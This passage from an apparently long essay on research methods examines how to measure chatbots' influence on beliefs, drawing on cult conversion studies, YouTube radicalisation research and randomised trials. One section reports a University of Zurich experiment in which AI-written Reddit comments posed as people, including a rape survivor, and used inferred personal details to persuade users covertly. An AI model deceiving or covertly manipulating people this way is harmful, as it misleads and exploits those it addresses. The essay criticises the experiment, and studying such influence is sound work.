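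| Random assignment | The average causal effect of a system or version | The effect on one person, most rare harms, and the effect of use that people choose |
| Follow-up after use stops | Whether the effect lasts | What longer use would have done |

With a baseline, Ruth doesn't have to remember her old view, but a single answer is a rough measure because people's answers vary from day to day. Suppose Ruth's answers have a standard deviation of one point even when her opinion stays the same. The difference between one answer before and one after then has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points, so chance could easily hide a real change of one point. If she answers nine times before and nine times after, and the variations are unrelated, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of √(1/9 + 1/9), or about 0.5 points.

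Asking so often causes problems. Ruth may remember her last number and repeat it, or start thinking about basic income because someone keeps asking her about it. Researchers can hide the question among unrelated ones, as Wolfe and Williams did when they asked about spanking. They can also skip the baseline question for a random part of the sample, to see whether answering it affects what people say later.

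### Why a baseline is not enough

Suppose a survey recorded Ruth at 3 before she used the chatbot and at 7 three months later. She really did move four points. The researcher then finds people who also started at 3, and who resemble her in age, politics and work, but who did not use a chatbot. Unemployment was in the news all summer, and on average these people moved from 3 to 6. So:

estimated effect = (7 − 3) − (6 − 3) = 1 point

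With only the baseline, the researcher might have credited the chatbot with all four points. But the estimate of one point is right only if Ruth would have moved as far as the non-users did without the chatbot. Perhaps people often start using chatbots when they are out of work, and few of the non-users had lost a job. If the non-users who did lose their jobs moved four points, the better estimate of the chatbot's effect on Ruth is zero.

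The researcher can match people on job loss only if the study asked about it. Earlier surveys offer a partial check. If support for basic income was already growing faster among future chatbot users than among other people in the spring, the groups were not comparable. Similar trends in the spring would be reassuring but would not rule out a difference that began in July.

The non-users' three-point change is also an average. If some of them moved five points and others didn't move at all, Ruth might have done either without the chatbot, so its effect on her could be anything from −1 to 4 points.

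### Random assignment and people's own choices

Random assignment makes groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. A researcher could offer a chatbot to a random half of a group of non-users, or randomly assign regular users to different versions, as Velez and colleagues did. Comparing versions will miss any effect that all the versions have, such as making people lonelier.

A trial also gives people conversations they might never have sought. Suppose 20% of participants would choose to discuss politics with a chatbot, and doing so moves them two points. The other 80% would not, and the conversation has no effect on them when a researcher asks them to have it. The trial's average is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.4 points, which understates the effect on the first group and overstates it for the second. The average can also overstate the effect on people who seek out such conversations,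 if they already agree with what they will hear.

*Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers on partisan television faced this difficulty earlier and tried to estimate effects separately for people who choose to watch. A study of chatbots could ask everyone beforehand what they would choose, then randomly assign the conversations and compare people who made the same choice. Even then, three months of assigned use may differ from three months of choosing to stay up at night talking to a chatbot.

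Rare harms are even harder to detect. If a chatbot causes a psychotic episode in one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has only about a 10% chance of including a case. Finding none would not be very reassuring, because it would rule out only rates above roughly 3 in 1,000, and that rate would mean 300,000 cases among 100 million users.

For such harms, researchers can compare rates in much larger populations. *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (Barker, 2011) uses suicide as an example. When newspapers report two or three suicides in a new religion, readers wonder what the group did to its members. A social scientist would compare the group's suicide rate with the rate among people of similar age and background, which might be twice as high. Rates among chatbot users need the same comparison, although users' mental health may differ from other people's before they start using chatbots.

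Follow-up surveys can show whether an effect lasts after the conversations end. But to learn how stopping affects people, researchers have to randomly assign who stops and when, because people who quit a chatbot on their own initiative may be the ones it influenced least or the ones it frightened.

### Asking people while they are changing

Short surveys in daily life, which psychologists call experience sampling, can shorten the time between an event and a person's report of it. Ruth might use her phone to rate her support for basic income three times a week, and also report her mood, her sleep and a few unrelated opinions. If her rating rises from about 3 to about 5 in the week after her conversation on 9 June, and rises again after she loses her job on 10 July, the researcher can date two increases that she might later remember as one.

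Researchers could also use the phone to ask what has been on her mind that day. Her reply would be closer to the reports of recent thoughts that Ericsson and Simon trusted than to an explanation given months later. Asking her right after a conversation records the arguments while they are fresh in her mind, and asking again the next day shows whether their effect lasted overnight.

These surveys still can't show what Ruth would have thought without the chatbot. People also skip questions when they are busy or upset, so someone who talks to a chatbot until four in the morning may leave the most important days blank. And frequent questions could make people notice changes they would otherwise have missed. To test for this, the researcher can survey a random half of the participants only once a month.

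### Observers who join early

Some changes happen in groups, where an observer can write down what people say before they know how things will turn out. For *Becoming Believers* (Smith and Stewart, 2011), one of the two researchers joined a new spiritualist circle with five other newcomers. The circle met every week for 18 months to discuss philosophy and "channel" the dead, which meant letting a spirit speak through them. Everyone in the circle knew about the study, unlike some of the Buddhists Snow had met. The researcher wrote up each session within 24 hours.

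Members took part in the rituals before they believed in them. Towards the end, the researcher appeared to channel a spirit and then told the group that no spirit had been involved. The leader insisted that the researcher had a remarkable gift. After the session, another member admitted that no spirit had been involved in her channelling either, and asked, "Do you think any of this is real?" A visitor watching her channel would probably have taken her for a believer. If she later came to believe, she might well have remembered those early sessions as real contact with the dead.

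The notes also show a phrase passing from the leader to a member. In her opening session, the leader told the newcomers they were right to suspect that "everything happens for a reason". About eight months after first meeting the leader, one woman said she had learned that "things in my life happen for a reason", as if experience had taught her. She may have believed this all along, but an interviewer who met her only at the end would have had no reason to ask where she got the words.

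By the end, Smith and Stewart counted two members as converts. Two others had accepted some of the beliefs and came only occasionally, and one had left. These numbers are too small to generalise from, and the article describes the same woman as both a dropout and a convert. The claim that unhappiness had prepared all five for conversion has weaker support than the observations, because it relies on what they recalled about their lives before they joined. The observer may also have changed what he was observing, since the woman might have kept her doubts to herself if he had not confessed first.

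Barker followed far more people. In the 1970s, newspapers and worried parents said that the Unification Church, Sun Myung Moon's movement, brainwashed its recruits. A member invited Barker to study the church, and she spent about two years getting independent funding and a membership list from which she could choose interviewees at random. She lived in the movement's centres, interviewed members for eight hours or more, and gave questionnaires to members and comparison groups. Her book *The making of a moonie* (Barker, 1984) also covered people who nearly joined, as a review in The Spectator (1984) noted.

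She tracked more than 1,000 people who agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. 90% did not join, and most of those who did left by their own choice within two years. So fewer than 5% of the people who went to a workshop were still members two years later. Nobody could have worked this out from the stories of converts or former members, because most of the people who attended were never either.

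Barker concluded that the movement's techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible, and her numbers support that. But pressure could still have influenced the 10% who joined, a large share for a movement that asked people to give up their careers. To estimate the workshop's effect, she would have needed to compare attendees with similar people who wanted to attend but could not.

*Psychological induction into the large-group* (Galanter, 1980), an American study, repeatedly tested people during a 21-day series of Unification Church workshops. After two days, 71% dropped out, and 9% eventually joined. The joiners accepted the church's teachings no more than the late dropouts did, but they had weaker personal ties outside the church, which may be what set them apart. A convert who says they joined because the teachings were true may therefore be describing something that the late dropouts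 also felt.

That comparison is based on about nine joiners, since Barker puts the number of potential converts at 104. Langone also points out that Galanter depended on the church's cooperation, and that in some of his studies the cooperation was so complete that it raised doubts about why members took part.

Barker's presence affected people too. Members could discuss doubts with her that they could not raise with outsiders, whom they saw as satanic, or with fellow members, who might report them. She also saw the pressure former members could face when giving their accounts. At a meeting of FAIR, a British group critical of cults, four former members said that they had liked the ideas and the enthusiasm, then became disillusioned or moved on. The audience, mostly relatives of converts, pressed them to say how the movements had brainwashed them, and one woman shouted, "We don't want to hear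 this."

### How researchers tested stories about YouTube

A dispute over YouTube shows what can happen when personal stories come before measurements. According to the news site The Markup, the writer Zeynep Tufekci called YouTube "the Great Radicalizer" in 2018, and a year later a personal story reached the front page of the New York Times. *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019) described Caleb Cain, a 26-year-old who had dropped out of college, broke and depressed, and spent years watching far-right videos. By the time he told the newspaper "I was brainwashed," he had rejected the far right and was warning other people about it.

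Cain gave the newspaper a log of more than 12,000 videos, going back to 2015. It supported his account of what he watched and showed that his viewing more than doubled in 2016, to nearly 4,000 videos. But his story starts in late 2014, when YouTube recommended a self-help video by Stefan Molyneux, a talk show host with a political agenda, and the log does not cover that recommendation.

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used a much larger set of browsing records, covering the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Only 36% of far-right video views came directly after another YouTube video, while 41% came from other websites. Far-right videos were no more common late in a session than early, but they should have been if the system steadily pushed people to extremes.

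These records did not include the recommendations that people ignored. Another 8% of far-right views came from YouTube's homepage, which also recommends videos, so recommendations might explain more than 36% of far-right views. Hosseinmardi and colleagues write that their analysis "says little about" whether particular people became radicalised.

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) used a browser extension, installed by 1,181 Americans in 2020, to record both what they watched and what YouTube recommended. The researchers counted a "rabbit hole" when someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme kind of channel without being subscribed to any channel of that kind. This accounted for 0.01% of video visits and happened to 3% of participants. 0.6% of participants, equivalent to about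 seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels.

Many of these participants had answered questions about race and gender in 2018, which gave the researchers a measured baseline. Heavy viewers of the extremist channels in 2020 had tended to express hostile views of women in 2018. The videos they watched in 2020 can't have caused those earlier views, but videos they watched before 2018 might have. YouTube had also changed its recommendations in 2019, so the study provides little evidence about the software that Cain used.

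Haroon and colleagues used automated accounts instead of people. For *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), they trained 100,000 accounts to imitate users and found that YouTube's recommendations were politically biased. This shows what YouTube recommended, but a real user with the same tastes might have found equally partisan videos without the recommendations.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) addressed that gap. The researchers took 125 real viewing histories, 93 of them from people who watched far-right channels. Four accounts watched the same 60 videos from a history. One then watched the next 60 that the real person had chosen, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations in three different ways. The researchers calculated:

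role of preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the recommended path

On average, people chose more partisan videos than they would have seen by just following the recommendations, and the difference was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. But earlier recommendations may have helped form those preferences, and an automated account has no beliefs for recommendations to change.

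Liu and colleagues built a site that resembled YouTube and randomly gave people slanted or balanced recommendations. They measured beliefs with surveys a week beforehand and again after viewing. The recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their views of gun control or the minimum wage. The published version, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), covers four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the experiments don't show what years of viewing might do. They also don't show how unusually susceptible people might respond.

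An experiment with longer exposure on another platform had a different result. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* describes the experiment, which randomly assigned people to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks.

These studies make it unlikely that YouTube's recommendations were radicalising large numbers of ordinary viewers after 2019. None of them tested whether the recommendations of 2014 to 2018 radicalised Cain, and nobody can now rerun that software on him. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) attributes the mixed results in this research partly to frequent changes in the algorithms and to platforms' limited cooperation with researchers. Companies also replace chatbots often, so a study should record which version each person used and keep logs from the first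 day onward.

### Persuading people without telling them

Researchers who want to measure hidden influence have a reason to keep it hidden, because people who know that a chatbot is meant to persuade them are harder to persuade. But the researchers also have to justify influencing people who have not agreed to it.

In 2025 this led to a dispute over an experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich. They had posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments over several months on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posed as people, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Some comments drew on personal details that software had inferred from a user's earlier posts. The forum's moderators, who ban undisclosed AI comments, learned of the experiment only afterwards and made it public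 that April.

The researchers argued that the test needed unsuspecting participants and that the findings would help protect people from malicious persuasion. They also said they had checked the comments before posting them. A university ethics committee had reviewed the project and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the complaints, the university issued a warning, Reddit announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish.

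Their defence is partly reasonable, since people on that forum had asked for counterarguments. But they had asked other people, not an AI, and may have given an argument more weight because they thought a rape survivor had written it. The experiment also measured persuasion by the forum's "deltas", which users award to comments that changed their view. A delta is a self-report, so the researchers deceived people and still got a measurement subject to the errors of self-report.

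Velez and colleagues got more consent for their study of covert persuasion by warning people about persuasive information, so that anyone who objected could refuse. Researchers can also choose topics on which a small shift in belief does little harm, forbid the AI to lie or invent a life story, and explain everything to participants at the end.

Explaining the study to participants at the end may not undo its effect on their views, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues found. A covert study should therefore show participants the opposing arguments, measure their views again later, and let them withdraw their data. Even with these precautions, researchers should not try to produce delusions or dependence. They can instead study these harms by testing changes they expect to help, such as a less flattering chatbot or a limit on use at night.

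### A study that uses people's accounts

Accounts are most useful when a study collects them alongside these measurements. Before anyone receives a chatbot, the researcher records participants' views on several topics and asks a random half of the participants to predict how three months of use would affect those views, and why. Only half are asked because making a prediction could influence what people notice. If Ruth predicts that a chatbot would win her over by answering her worry about work, and later says that it did, she may be repeating her theory rather than remembering the conversation.

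The researcher then randomly assigns people to a chatbot that argues for basic income when the subject arises, a chatbot that takes no side, or no chatbot. Participants consent knowing that some versions may try to influence them. The researcher tracks their views with short surveys during the three months and for some months afterwards.

At the end, everyone describes in their own words what has changed and why. The interviewer mentions the chatbot only after that, and then asks the counterfactual pair of questions. Suppose 40% of people who used the arguing chatbot say it made them more supportive, and 25% of those who used the neutral one say the same. If the neutral group's views changed no more than those of people without a chatbot, many of that 25% are probably wrong about the chatbot's effect, and some of the 40% probably are too.

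The researcher can also compare each person's claim with an estimate based on similar people who had no chatbot.

| Person | Measured change | Average change without a chatbot | Estimated effect | Effect the person claims | What an interview might explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | +4 | +3 | +1 | +4 | False attribution of part of the change |
| Omar | +4 | +1 | +3 | 0 | Missed influence |
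| Ines | 0 | +3 | −3 | 0 | Whether the chatbot kept her view from changing |
| Dan | +2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | Why his claim and the estimate agree |

Ines did not change her mind, so she would not appear in a collection of stories about changed minds. Without the comparison group, neither she nor the researcher would have reason to suspect that the chatbot had any effect.

The estimates for individuals are rough, so Omar may be right. Some of the people with the largest gaps will have been chosen because their answers happened to be unusual that day, so the researcher should measure their views again before the interview. The researcher should also interview people with smaller gaps, like Dan. If Ruth and Dan both say that they trusted the chatbot, trust does not explain why her claim was further from the estimate than his. The interviewers should not know whose gap was large until they have heard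 each person's account.

Interviews can reveal things that the trial did not measure. A one-point shift may mean quite different things for two people if one has only found a better argument and the other has stopped speaking to her brother. Questionnaires also cover only the harms that researchers thought of beforehand. In the spiritualist circle, one woman became confused about what to believe because other members seemed able to reach her dead mother and she could not. A question about belief in spirits would have recorded her doubt but not the reason for it.

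Researchers can test such reasons as hypotheses in the next trial. Suppose several people in Omar's position say they looked up the chatbot's claims elsewhere and credited the websites. The researcher can then randomly vary whether the chatbot provides links, and see whether people with links are less likely to mention the chatbot when they explain what changed their minds.
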